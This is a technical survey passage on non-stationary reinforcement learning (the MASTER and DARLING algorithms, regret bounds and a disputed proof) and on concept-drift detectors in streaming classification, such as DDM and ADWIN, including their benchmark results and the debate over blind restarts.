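In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit problem, an action affects the options the agent has next as well as its immediate reward. The agent is in one of S states at each step. When it takes one of A actions, it receives a reward and moves to the next state. The average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the step. Most of the theory divides time into T episodes of H steps. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step. Here, dynamic regret compares the agent's policy in each episode with the best policy for that episode.

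### What is harder than in a bandit

In one example, an agent moves through a corridor of 11 rooms. In each room, one of two doors leads to the next room and the other leads back to the first. An episode lasts 11 steps, and the agent gets a reward only in the last room.

If the two doors in room 5 swap, every room still gives the same rewards as before, but an agent that keeps using the old doors never reaches the last room again. A test on the rewards in each room can't detect this change, because the agent collects no new rewards from the last room to compare with the old ones. The detector has to monitor where actions lead as well as their rewards. With 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, up to 2,000 mean rewards and 50,000 transition probabilities could change.

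The agent also has to reach the place where the change happened. In a bandit, one forced pull is enough to sample any arm. In the corridor, an agent that picks doors at random reaches the last room in one episode out of 1,024 on average. If it has settled for a small reward near the start and the last room begins to give a larger reward, it needs ten correct choices in a row to detect the change.

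### Restarting on a schedule

The simplest approach is to restart at fixed times without testing for change. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer included such a scheme when they introduced UCRL2 in 2010. UCRL2 keeps a confidence set of MDPs around the rewards and transitions it has observed and plans for the most favorable one, like the optimistic agent described earlier. In a changing world, it discards its data at times that depend on the number of changes, which the designer must know. A later version of UCRL2 restarts when a Bayesian change-point test, related to Adams and MacKay's method, detects a change in the transitions.

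Restarting on a fixed schedule leads to more regret than restarting exactly when the world changes. Suppose that the agent restarts every W steps and that its regret over W steps in a stable world is about √W. Over T steps, relearning then adds about T/√W of regret. Each of N changes can also make the agent perform badly until the next restart, which adds up to NW in total. These two amounts are equal when W = (T/N)^(2/3), and each is then $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 5 changes in a million steps, each is about 17,000, while an agent that restarted exactly at the changes would have a total regret of only about 2,400.

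### MASTER

Wei and Luo (2021) proposed the MASTER algorithm in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. It aims for the smaller loss and is prior-free, meaning it needs no advance knowledge of how often or how much the world changes. It can use many existing learners as its base. In a stable world, the base learner must produce an optimistic estimate before each round, at least as high as the best policy's average reward. The average gap between these estimates and the learner's actual rewards must also shrink at a known rate, usually 1/√t after t rounds. UCB-type learners meet both conditions. In episodic MDPs, a round is a whole episode.

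Wei and Luo split regret into two parts:

$$\sum_t (f^*_t - \tilde f_t) + \sum_t(\tilde f_t - R_t),$$

where $f^*_t$ is what the best policy earns on average in round t, $\tilde f_t$ is the optimistic estimate and $R_t$ is the reward. The agent can compute the second sum, which grows when the policy in use gets worse. It cannot compute the first, which grows when a neglected policy gets better.

To detect such an improvement, MASTER starts fresh copies of the learner. A new copy has no old data, so it explores again and can find the improved policy. MASTER works in blocks of rounds that double in length, and at the start of each block it randomly schedules copies of different lengths. The table shows this schedule for some of the lengths in a block of 1,024 rounds, assuming a learner whose regret is about the square root of the number of rounds.

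| Length of copy | Possible starting points | Probability of starting at each | Expected copies | Their total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 32 |
| 64 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 | 32 |

When several copies overlap, the shortest one acts and learns while the others pause. Short copies detect only large improvements but do so quickly, and longer copies can detect smaller improvements. The probabilities make every length add the same amount of regret, so running all the lengths gives only a logarithmic factor more regret than running one copy for the whole block.

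Two tests decide when to restart:

- Test 1 runs when a copy finishes. It compares the copy's average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. In a stable world that estimate is an upper limit on what any policy can earn on average, so a copy that earns clearly more reveals a change.
- Test 2 runs after every round. It averages the gap between the optimistic estimates and the rewards since the block began, and raises an alarm if the gap is larger than the learner's guarantee allows.

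In the bandit example, arm B's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the agent plays arm A, whose average reward is 0.6. The agent's optimistic estimate has settled just above 0.6. A new copy that runs long enough finds B and earns nearly 0.9, which Test 1 can detect.

Wei and Luo prove that MASTER's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$ or $V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt T$, whichever is smaller, where $N$ is the number of changes and $V$ is the variation budget for drift. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. The result covers bandits and episodic MDPs. For a single endless run, the designer must know either how long it can take to travel between states or how much the world changes. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term of order $T^{3/4}$.

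An endless run also causes a problem with the confidence set. Suppose that only the left door leads out of a room, and that after a change only the right door does. If the agent tried the right door before the change and the left one after, it has seen both fail, although one of them always led out. A planner that trusts a narrow confidence set around these data overestimates how hard it is to leave, and its plans can be very poor. In 2020, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu dealt with this by widening the set by a constant. Wei and Luo widen it only as far as the planner needs and restart if the total widening gets too large, since that is a sign that the world has changed.

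### Why MASTER's tests rarely fire

Wei and Luo published no experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out how long a run must be before the tests can raise an alarm at all. The threshold for Test 1, after a copy of n rounds, is

$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(n),$$

where ρ(n) is the learner's guaranteed average regret per round, which is at least 1/√n, and δ is an error probability. The test compares this threshold with the difference between an average reward and an estimate. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 1. In a run of 50,000 rounds, the threshold is at least 43 even for a copy that lasts the whole run.

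Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that both tests can fire only if the run has at least about 1.24 billion steps. Test 1 sets this limit. The threshold for Test 2 is a third as high, and by the same arithmetic it could fire in runs of about 80 million steps or more. These figures assume the largest possible change and the most lenient settings. The minimum for both tests to fire is about 313 billion steps if the difference never exceeds 0.1, and at least 143 billion with the guarantee that Wei and Luo use for a two-armed bandit.

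The regret bound has the same trouble. An agent can't lose more than 1 unit per step, so a bound larger than T gives no information. With its constants and logarithms included, the bound is at least

$$24(\log_2 T+1)\log T\,\sqrt T\,(1+15\log T),$$

which stays above T until the run reaches about 4×10¹⁴ steps. For 50,000 steps, it is over 3,000 times the largest possible loss.

In runs of realistic length, an alarm therefore never causes MASTER to restart. It still starts over at each new block and launches short copies at random, so it behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated bandits with abrupt changes, and algorithms with a change detector consistently did better than MASTER.

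MASTER's idea may still work despite its large constants. Someone could lower its thresholds to values that work in simulations, as researchers do with GLR's, though its guarantee would no longer hold. Comparing MASTER at its proven thresholds with GLR at tuned ones therefore exaggerates how much they differ.

### Is the proof wrong?

In April 2026, the same three researchers raised a more serious objection. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) claim that the proof of MASTER's regret bound contains an error. The paper proposes a rival algorithm, and they also developed DAL, another competitor.

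The claim concerns Lemma 17, which limits how long an undetected improvement can cause losses. Suppose a neglected policy has improved so much that a 16-round copy would reveal it. In the block of 1,024 rounds above, MASTER can start such a copy every 16 rounds, and does so with probability 1/8 each time. If these draws are independent, the probability that it starts none in 40 consecutive opportunities is about 0.5%, so a long delay is unlikely.

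The proof counts only opportunities that come before the block ends. An alarm ends the block early, and whether there is an alarm depends on which copies have run. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that knowing the block is still running therefore gives information about the draws, so the probability is no longer 1/8 and the draws are no longer independent. They add that dropping the condition that the block is still running doesn't help, because after a restart the new block has its opportunities in different rounds. In the main text they call the bound invalid and say that, to their knowledge, the error can't be fixed. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they doubt that there is an easy fix and say the error could make the bound invalid.

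The objection may not be decisive. If you flip a coin until it first comes up heads and are still flipping at the fifth flip, the first four must have been tails, but the fifth is still as likely to be heads as tails. Similarly, whether a MASTER block is still running at round t depends on the tests in earlier rounds. The draw that decides whether a copy starts at round t has no effect until that round, so the probability that one starts should still be 1/8. However, the proof also uses the optimistic estimate from round t itself, which a copy starting in that round would change. Counting from the next round might fix that.

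As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply or repair, or independently confirmed the error. Until the question is settled, later results that build on MASTER are also in doubt. For example, *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound for a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, by showing that it can closely imitate MASTER. Even a correct proof for MASTER would not change the 2024 findings about run length.

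### How much any agent must lose

How well could any agent do? Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that every agent must have regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$$

in some MDP with N abrupt changes. They describe this as the first such bound for abrupt changes in MDPs with episodes.

In their hardest cases, the agent chooses when to leave a waiting state, then walks down a tree of choices to a leaf, where one more action leads to a good or a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and the bad state gives none. The two outcomes are almost equally likely everywhere, but one combination of leaf, action and step makes the good state slightly more likely. Each change can alter which combination is best.

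There are on the order of SAH combinations, and each is like a bandit arm with rewards up to about H. The regret over n episodes is therefore of order H√(SAHn), or √(SAH³n). Adding this up over N+1 stable segments, as in the bandit lower bound, gives the result, which does not account for the difficulty of detecting the changes.

The constant in the proven lower bound is small. With 8 states, 4 actions, 12 steps per episode, 5 changes and a million episodes, the bound is about 2,500 units out of a possible 12 million. MASTER's bound for such problems is of order √(SAH⁵NT), so even if its proof is correct, it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H and logarithmic factors.

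### DARLING

DARLING, the algorithm in the 2026 paper, extends DAL's approach to MDPs. Instead of forced pulls, it runs a probing episode at regular intervals, in which it picks every action at random. As in DAL, only the detector uses the probing data, and the detector uses no other data.

DARLING tests the environment directly, whereas MASTER tests whether the rewards match the learner's guarantee. For every combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps a history of the rewards and a separate history for each possible next state, adding a 1 if the agent went there and a 0 if it didn't. Every history contains numbers between 0 and 1, so a GLR test can check it for a change in the mean. After any alarm, DARLING restarts completely at the end of the episode.

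In the corridor with the swapped doors, one history records whether the left door in room 5 leads to room 6. Its entries switch from all ones to all zeros, so the change is easy to detect. DARLING's disadvantage is that it restarts after any change it detects, even one in a state that no good policy visits. By contrast, MASTER's tests respond only to changes that affect rewards.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's regret matches the lower bound, apart from logarithms, under two conditions.

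**Reachability.** An agent that acts at random must have a probability of at least p of being in each state at each step. Taken literally, no MDP with more than one state can meet this at the first step, where the agent is in a single given state, so it must be meant for states that can occur at that step. To collect n samples of one action in one state, with a share α of probing episodes, DARLING needs about

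$$\frac{An}{p\,\alpha}$$

episodes. With 4 actions, p = 0.01, 5% probing and 100 samples, that is 800,000 episodes. In the corridor, p is 1/1,024 for the last room, and 100 samples of one of its two doors take about 4 million episodes. The base learner may walk to that room in every episode, but DARLING's detector doesn't use those visits.

As with DAL, changes must be far enough apart for the detector to detect each one and then collect new data before the next. If each step takes 800,000 episodes, changes must be at least 1.6 million episodes apart.

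MASTER's theorem requires neither condition. Its copies explore by optimism, which directs them to states with little data instead of leaving them to reach those states by chance. If its proof is correct, MASTER has the more general guarantee, but only for extremely long runs.

Some MDPs have too many states to visit them all, or infinitely many. Cheng, Yang and Liang proposed a prior-free method for one such family in 2023, but their analysis assumes a positive minimum probability of moving to each state from any other. This assumption cannot hold with infinitely many states, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

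DARLING avoids this in linear MDPs, where d known features of each state and action determine the rewards and transitions through unknown weights. As in a linear bandit, d well-chosen combinations of state and action at each step are enough to check all the weights. The agent has to find combinations that it visits often, so it acts at random for a number of episodes after every restart. With 10 features, 4 actions, 20 steps and 50,000 episodes, the theorem's formula gives about 32,000 such episodes, almost two-thirds of the run.

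### DARLING's experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DARLING with MASTER and with algorithms that restart on a schedule or gradually discount old data. They used five small MDPs, such as grids of connected rooms, and five linear MDPs, and ran each for 50,000 episodes. Abrupt changes came at random times and as often as in DAL's tests, averaging up to about 659 per run. They also tested gradual drift.

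DARLING earned the most total reward in every test with abrupt changes. It also did well under drift, beating Restart-Q-UCB, which must be given the amount of change in advance, in the small MDPs. It ran faster than MASTER, taking 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the small MDPs and 1.67 in the linear ones.

These experiments give little evidence on whether the two conditions matter in practice, because almost all of them violate both. They may not give much evidence on detection either, for the same reason as DAL's tests. For small MDPs, the paper sets the share of probing episodes by the formula from DAL's theorem, with SAH in place of K. With 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 50,000 episodes, the share starts at one probing episode in about 1,170, which at that rate gives 43 in the whole run. Each combination of state, action and step gets less than half a sample on average. With the paper's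 threshold, the GLR test needs at least 14 samples of the same combination to detect a change, even if a transition probability jumps from 0 to 1. Even at the first step, where all the probing episodes start, 43 episodes give only about 11 samples per action.

If the experiments followed this schedule and the detector used only probing data, most of the alarms could not have occurred. In the setting with the most frequent changes, about 15 changes would also have occurred between one probing episode and the next.

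DARLING's advantage could then have come largely from its base learner. For the small MDPs, it used UCB-MQ, whose regret in a stable world matches the best possible order. Wei and Luo pair MASTER with an older learner, Q-UCB, whose guaranteed regret is larger by a factor of H. Running UCB-MQ without a detector would separate the learner's effect from the detector's. Gerogiannis and colleagues also found that the choice of monitored combinations made almost no difference in the linear MDPs. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the same result would also be expected if the detector rarely fired.

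## How do drift detectors perform in streaming classification?

DARLING's detector had few observations of any one state, so the DARLING experiments were a weak test of detection. Streaming classification gives a detector far more data. A classifier is a program that assigns items to classes, for example by predicting whether the price of electricity will rise or fall. Items arrive one at a time, and the classifier predicts each item's class, then receives the correct class, or label, and learns from it. It gets the label whatever it predicted, so it doesn't need forced exploration.

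Researchers call any change in the data "concept drift," whether it is abrupt or gradual. Most drift detectors monitor the classifier's errors as a sequence, with 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. A rise in the average of this sequence, the error rate, suggests that what the classifier learned is out of date. An alarm usually leads to a restart, in which a new classifier replaces the old one and learns from recent items.

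### Real and virtual drift

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) defines real drift as a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given an item's inputs X. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y|X) stays the same.

Suppose a bank's classifier predicts which borrowers will default. Real drift occurs if a recession makes people of the same age and income more likely to default than before. Virtual drift occurs if the bank starts lending to more young people, but people of each age and income default as often as before.

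Real drift makes some of the old data wrong, so the classifier needs retraining. After virtual drift, the old data are still right, and it is usually better to keep them and give more weight to the kinds of items that have become common, or collect more of those items.

The error rate alone can't distinguish real drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, from a change in the inputs alone. Suppose a bank's classifier is wrong about 5% of older borrowers and 20% of younger ones. If the share of younger borrowers rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, although the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. Real drift can also leave the error rate almost unchanged, for example if it affects only a rare kind of borrower. Iovine and colleagues argue that a detector should respond only when errors rise, not when they fall.

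Other detectors directly compare recent inputs with older ones. D3, for example, trains a second classifier to tell them apart and raises an alarm if it succeeds. These detectors need no labels, but they can't detect a change that affects only the labels.

### DDM and EDDM

João Gama and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in 2004. If $p_i$ is the classifier's error rate over its first i items and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of $p_i$ is

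$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

DDM stores the values $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It then has two levels:

$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i > p_{min} + 2s_{min}, \qquad \text{drift: } p_i + s_i > p_{min} + 3s_{min}.$$

*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) explains that, at the warning level, the system starts storing items for a possible update. At the drift level, the system replaces the classifier. The new classifier can start by learning from the stored items, much as a bandit algorithm can keep the data from after the estimated change-point.

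Suppose a classifier got 10% of its first 1,000 items wrong, and its error rate then jumps to 30%. DDM's drift level is 0.128. If errors occur at exactly these average rates, the warning comes after about 50 new items and the alarm after about 104. The same jump takes about 310 items to detect if it comes after 10,000 items, and about 3,000 if it comes after a million. DDM has a milder form of the running mean's problem, because old results dilute new ones.

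DDM can also raise false alarms easily. The term $s_i$ on the left is about as large as $s_{min}$, so the error rate has to rise by only about two standard deviations to reach the drift level, and DDM tests for this after every item. False alarms are especially likely at the start of a run. DDM usually waits for 30 items before it begins testing, but a classifier with a true error rate of 5% has a 21% chance of getting all 30 right. Then $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$ are both zero, and the classifier's first mistake raises an alarm.

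The Early Drift Detection Method, or EDDM, followed in 2006. It tracks the number of items between consecutive errors, which shrinks when errors become more frequent. If $p'_i$ is the average gap so far and $s'_i$ the standard deviation of the gaps, EDDM computes

$$\frac{p'_i + 2s'_i}{p'_{max} + 2s'_{max}},$$

where the denominator is the largest value that the numerator has reached. It gives a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90, once there have been at least 30 errors.

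These limits are tight for such noisy data. At an error rate of 10%, the gaps between errors average 10 items, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. After 30 errors, the average gap therefore has a standard error of about 1.7 items, or 17%, so it can easily fall by 10% by chance.

### ADWIN and other Hoeffding-bound detectors

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent errors and adjusts its length automatically. After each new item, it tries every split of the window into an older part with $n_0$ items and a newer part with $n_1$ items. If the average errors of the two parts differ by at least

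$$\epsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n}, \qquad n = n_0 + n_1,$$

it drops the oldest items and checks again until no split differs by that much. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and δ sets how readily ADWIN cuts. A system that uses ADWIN as a detector treats each cut as an alarm.

ADWIN is closely related to the GLR test. Squaring both sides and multiplying by 2m turns the condition into

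$$\frac{n_0n_1}{n}\cdot 2(\hat\mu_{0}-\hat\mu_{1})^2 \ge \ln\frac{4n}{\delta},$$

where $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$ are the averages of the two parts. The left side is the squared-difference version of the GLR statistic, so the two tests differ only in their thresholds and in what happens after an alarm.

The same classifier processes 1,000 items at a 10% error rate before the rate jumps to 30%. With δ = 0.002, m is about 91 after 100 new items and the limit is 0.28, so a difference of 0.2 is too small for ADWIN to cut. After 226 new items, m is about 184 and the limit falls just below 0.2, so ADWIN cuts, with about twice DDM's delay. But if the jump came after a million items, ADWIN would need only about 270 new ones, compared with about 3,000 for DDM.

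ADWIN also drops only as many old items as it must. If the classifier stays in place, about 430 of the 1,000 old items are still in the window after 300 new ones, and about 225 after 1,000 new ones. They remain because, with so few old items left, a difference of 0.2 no longer exceeds the limit.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on ADWIN's false alarms and misses. The false-alarm bound is δ at each step, so with δ = 0.002, a run of 10,000 items could have up to 20 false alarms on average. In practice there are usually far fewer, but the guarantee is weaker than the whole-run guarantee that bandit algorithms need. Storing every error would take too much memory, so the efficient version of ADWIN keeps totals for groups of items, using larger groups for older items. River, a popular software library, also runs the test only once every 32 items by default, which can delay an alarm by up to 31 items.

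Other detectors use similar ideas with less computation. *Learning with Online Drift Detection* describes one that applies Hoeffding's inequality at a single well-chosen cut-point, so the computation per item stays constant. Many others compare two windows of fixed length, and the length is hard to choose, as it was for M-UCB with bandits. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows can miss rapid drifts, while small ones may miss gradual changes.

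### Tests with known drift points

To score a detector, researchers need to know when the data changed. Real streams rarely come with this information, so most studies generate artificial data or insert changes into real data. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors on a real stream with a known change, a dataset of Australian electricity prices. On 2 May 1997, new rules opened wholesale electricity trade between several states, and three inputs that had been constant until then began to fluctuate.

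In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted one change at a random point in the second half of each. The change was one of four kinds: swapping one class's label for another, reordering the input columns, removing items with a high value of one input, or removing many items of one class. They tested an abrupt and a gradual version of each kind, with 50 runs for each combination.

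They compared 14 detectors, most of which monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as items arrive. For each dataset, they chose a detector's settings using the other six datasets, so that no detector was tuned on the data used to test it. The table shows some of the F1 scores for abrupt drift. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of drifts that the detector caught), and a perfect detector would score 1.

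| Detector | Columns reordered | Labels swapped | High values removed | One class made rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| STEPD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DDM | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ABCD, inputs only | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most reliable detectors overall, but even they scored poorly on most kinds of change. SEED compares older and newer errors, much as ADWIN does, while STEPD compares the classifier's latest accuracy with its earlier accuracy. The version of ABCD that monitors only the inputs was almost perfect when the columns changed places, but it was useless when only the labels changed.

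Low precision was the main problem for several detectors. DDM caught between 69% and 89% of the gradual drifts, depending on the type of drift, but on average at least 92% of its alarms were false. A system that retrained after every alarm would usually be retraining when no drift had occurred.

### Is gradual drift harder to detect?

Most detectors scored lower on gradual drift in Cerqueira and colleagues' seven datasets. ADWIN's recall fell from 55% to 10% on reordered columns and from 47% to 27% on swapped labels.

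Iovine and colleagues found the same pattern with 10 detectors on 16 datasets. They used a deliberately simple classifier that divides the possible inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. They tested nine combinations of grid size and memory length and kept every detector at its default settings. Their main score is the product of the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that were correct, and a factor that falls as detection delay grows. The lowest scores were mostly on datasets with gradual drift.

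On the three artificial streams in Cerqueira and colleagues' study, by contrast, almost every detector scored higher when the drift was gradual. On one stream, ADWIN's score rose from 0.04 to 0.54. The scoring rule may partly explain this. It accepts an alarm from the start of the drift until a deadline after its end, so a slow drift gives a detector more time to raise a correct alarm, even by chance. Iovine and colleagues count the deadline from the start of the drift, so a detector gets no extra time when the change is slow. How much harder gradual drift appears therefore depends partly on where the deadline is counted from.

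### Rankings change with the classifier

Iovine and colleagues also ran three detectors on one artificial stream with three ordinary classifiers. Naive Bayes treats each input as separate evidence about the label. A Hoeffding adaptive tree is a Hoeffding tree that replaces branches when they become inaccurate. The score below is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. Higher scores are better.

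| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM was the best of the three detectors with naive Bayes and by far the worst with a Hoeffding tree. It averaged about 238,000 items between false alarms with naive Bayes, but only about 1,400 with the tree.

Cerqueira and colleagues, by contrast, report that rankings stayed largely the same across five classifiers, in a test with one dataset and one kind of drift. Their scores support this for SEED and STEPD, which did well with all five, but the other detectors varied more. One of the Hoeffding-bound detectors ranked first with one classifier and eighth with another. Page-Hinkley scored between 0 and 0.06 with four classifiers and 0.78 with the fifth. Both comparisons are small, but the scores in both suggest that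 a detector's result with one classifier poorly predicts its result with another.

### Comparing detectors at equal false-alarm rates

A sensitive detector can look fast and thorough because it raises alarms constantly. Oda (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *What Changed?*. He tested four kinds of stream, with 10 runs of each. Each stream had 20,000 items, and any change came halfway through. Two kinds had real drift: SEA, in which the label depends on whether the sum of two inputs exceeds a threshold that moves, and STAGGER, in which a simple logical rule changes. The third had virtual drift, and the fourth had no drift.

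At default settings, EDDM raised false alarms in every run, and DDM did so in 80% of the runs without drift. Oda then tried a range of settings for each detector on separate streams without drift and looked for one that raised no false alarms:

- DDM and EDDM had no such setting in the range he tried.
- Page-Hinkley had one, but with it the test missed every SEA drift.
- ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA drifts, the same as with its default settings.

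All the error-based detectors that passed this step still raised alarms under virtual drift. A system that retrained after those alarms would do so unnecessarily.

Changes in SEA are hard to detect because they are small. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, calculate that the changes in its standard version raise the error rate by 8.5 to 21 percentage points. ADWIN would need about 1,300 new items to detect a rise of 8.5 points after 10,000 items, according to its formula with δ = 0.002, as long as the classifier doesn't adapt in the meantime.

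Oda's own monitor trains two classifiers to guess whether an item is recent or old, one from the inputs alone and one from the inputs and the label. If the label doesn't help, the relation between inputs and labels is probably unchanged, and the monitor reports either virtual drift or no drift. It had no false alarms, no misses and no mistakes about the type of drift. It took 500 to 1,650 items to raise an alarm, whereas DDM sometimes needed as few as 21. Oda designed both the monitor and the test. With zero false alarms in 40 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

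He also found that when labels arrived 1,000 items late, real drift took 2,300 items to detect instead of 1,300. Detection of virtual drift wasn't delayed, because the test for it doesn't use labels.

### When the classifier recovers before the alarm

A classifier that keeps learning can remove the evidence a detector needs. Minato and colleagues studied this with an adaptive random forest, a group of 10 Hoeffding trees that vote on each prediction. Each tree has its own internal ADWIN detector, and when that detector raises an alarm, a new tree replaces the old one. An external detector monitors the errors of the whole forest.

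In 1,080 simulated changes in financial data, an external Page-Hinkley test detected none when it monitored the adaptive forest and 932 when it monitored a single ordinary Hoeffding tree. The result with the single tree is far better than the test's results in Cerqueira and colleagues' experiments, probably because the classifiers made no errors before the change in these streams, so every error was evidence of a change. An external ADWIN detected 1,063 of the changes when it monitored the adaptive forest, because it compares averages and doesn't have to build up a total.

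After the error rate rises by Δ, a CUSUM-type test with threshold λ and tolerance ε for small changes needs about $\lambda/(\Delta - \epsilon)$ items to raise an alarm. With λ = 50, ε = 0.01 and a rise of 33 percentage points, that is about 156 items. If the forest recovers sooner, the test's running total starts to shrink and the alarm doesn't come. The test raised no alarms in 100 runs of this case. About 98.6% of the fall in errors came from ordinary learning in the trees that stayed, rather than from replacing trees.

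Larger changes can be harder to detect. With λ = 25, the test caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points but only 4% of changes that raised it by 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to the larger changes.

Missing a change that an adaptive forest has already recovered from doesn't harm its predictions for long, but it matters if people rely on the alarm to learn that the world has changed. With adaptation turned off, Page-Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes, but in another simulation, a forest without adaptation was about 24 percentage points less accurate after the most severe changes.

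On noisier data, the same combination fails in the opposite way, by raising too many alarms. One real dataset records insects flying past a sensor while researchers change the temperature, and one version of it has a single gradual drift at a documented time. On that version, Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms when it monitored an ordinary tree and 86 when it monitored the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to new trees that replace old ones too early and make many errors at first. ADWIN did little better on this data, with an F1 score of 0.06.

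### Do alarms make the classifier better?

Papers that propose a detector often test it by replacing the classifier after each alarm and measuring the resulting accuracy. Albert Bifet criticized this test in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He showed that a rule that restarts the classifier without detecting anything could also improve accuracy, and he attributed this to dependence between neighboring items. For example, if the price of electricity has just risen, it will probably rise again in the next period. A restarted classifier often relies on the latest labels, so it does well on such data whether or not anything has changed.

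Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested this idea on 11 data streams in *The Window Dilemma*. The table shows the accuracy of naive Bayes on four of them with a detector, without one, and with a restart every 60 items. It also shows the accuracy of a rule that repeats the last label.

| Stream | No restarts | DDM | ADWIN | Restart every 60 items | Repeat the last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
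| Electricity prices | 76.3% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Forest types | 56.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 53.6% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 54.2% | 25.0% |
| Insects, incremental drift | 46.5% | 52.5% | 52.6% | 39.2% | 15.9% |

On the first two streams, both detectors improved accuracy, but blind restarts improved it more. Repeating the last label was also more accurate than using either detector. Naive Bayes was more accurate with blind restarts than with DDM on nine of the 11 streams, and more accurate than with ADWIN on eight.

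Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared the adaptive random forest with two ordinary random forests that have no detector and retrain from scratch at fixed intervals, one on all past data and the other on only the latest batch. When the adaptive forest updated after every item, it had the best median rank of all 22 methods, but a forest that updated after every item without a detector came close behind. When the adaptive forest could update only as often as the ordinary forests, the one trained on all past data beat it on eight of the 11 streams, and the one trained on the latest batch beat it on seven. They ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping the data and retraining works as well.

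They also object that there is usually no way to check an alarm on real data. Detectors compare windows, and the result depends on where the windows begin and end, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Suppose a mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. The averages of the two halves are about 2.5 and 7.5, so the test finds a difference of 5, but neither average describes the start or the end. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that the alarm was right, because frequent retraining can improve accuracy on its own.

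### The case for detectors

The detectors clearly beat blind restarts on the two insect streams, where researchers deliberately changed the conditions. A longer restart interval might have done better, since 60 items are probably too few to learn six classes from 33 inputs. But the designer would have to know the right interval in advance, and Bifet and Gavaldà built ADWIN so that nobody has to guess it.

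Blind restarts also do more harm to classifiers that need a lot of data. With Hoeffding trees, DDM beat blind restarts on seven of the 11 streams. On one stream of 1,901 items, restarting every 32 items cut the tree's accuracy from 90% to 64%, while DDM left it at 90%.

The ordinary forests' success depends on storage and computation. The forest trained on all past data has to keep every item, and it retrained about 900 times on the electricity stream. It did worse than the forest trained on the latest batch on both insect streams, by 63% to 70% in the abrupt case. Past data helped on eight of the 11 streams and hurt on the other three, so a designer still needs a way to tell when to discard old data.

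Labels can cost money too, which makes needless retraining expensive. Oda compared the accuracy of several responses to drift, where each retraining used 2,000 labels. Retraining after an alarm raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on SEA and from 60.4% to 86.2% on STAGGER. Under virtual drift, it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A policy that retrained only when his monitor reported real drift had the same gains on SEA and STAGGER and used no labels under virtual drift. Oda did not test a policy that retrains on a fixed schedule, so his results don't resolve Bifet's objection.

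## How should false alarms be weighed against missed changes?

A designer can weigh false alarms against missed changes by measuring the loss from each in the same units and choosing the threshold with the smallest total loss.

### Adding up the two costs

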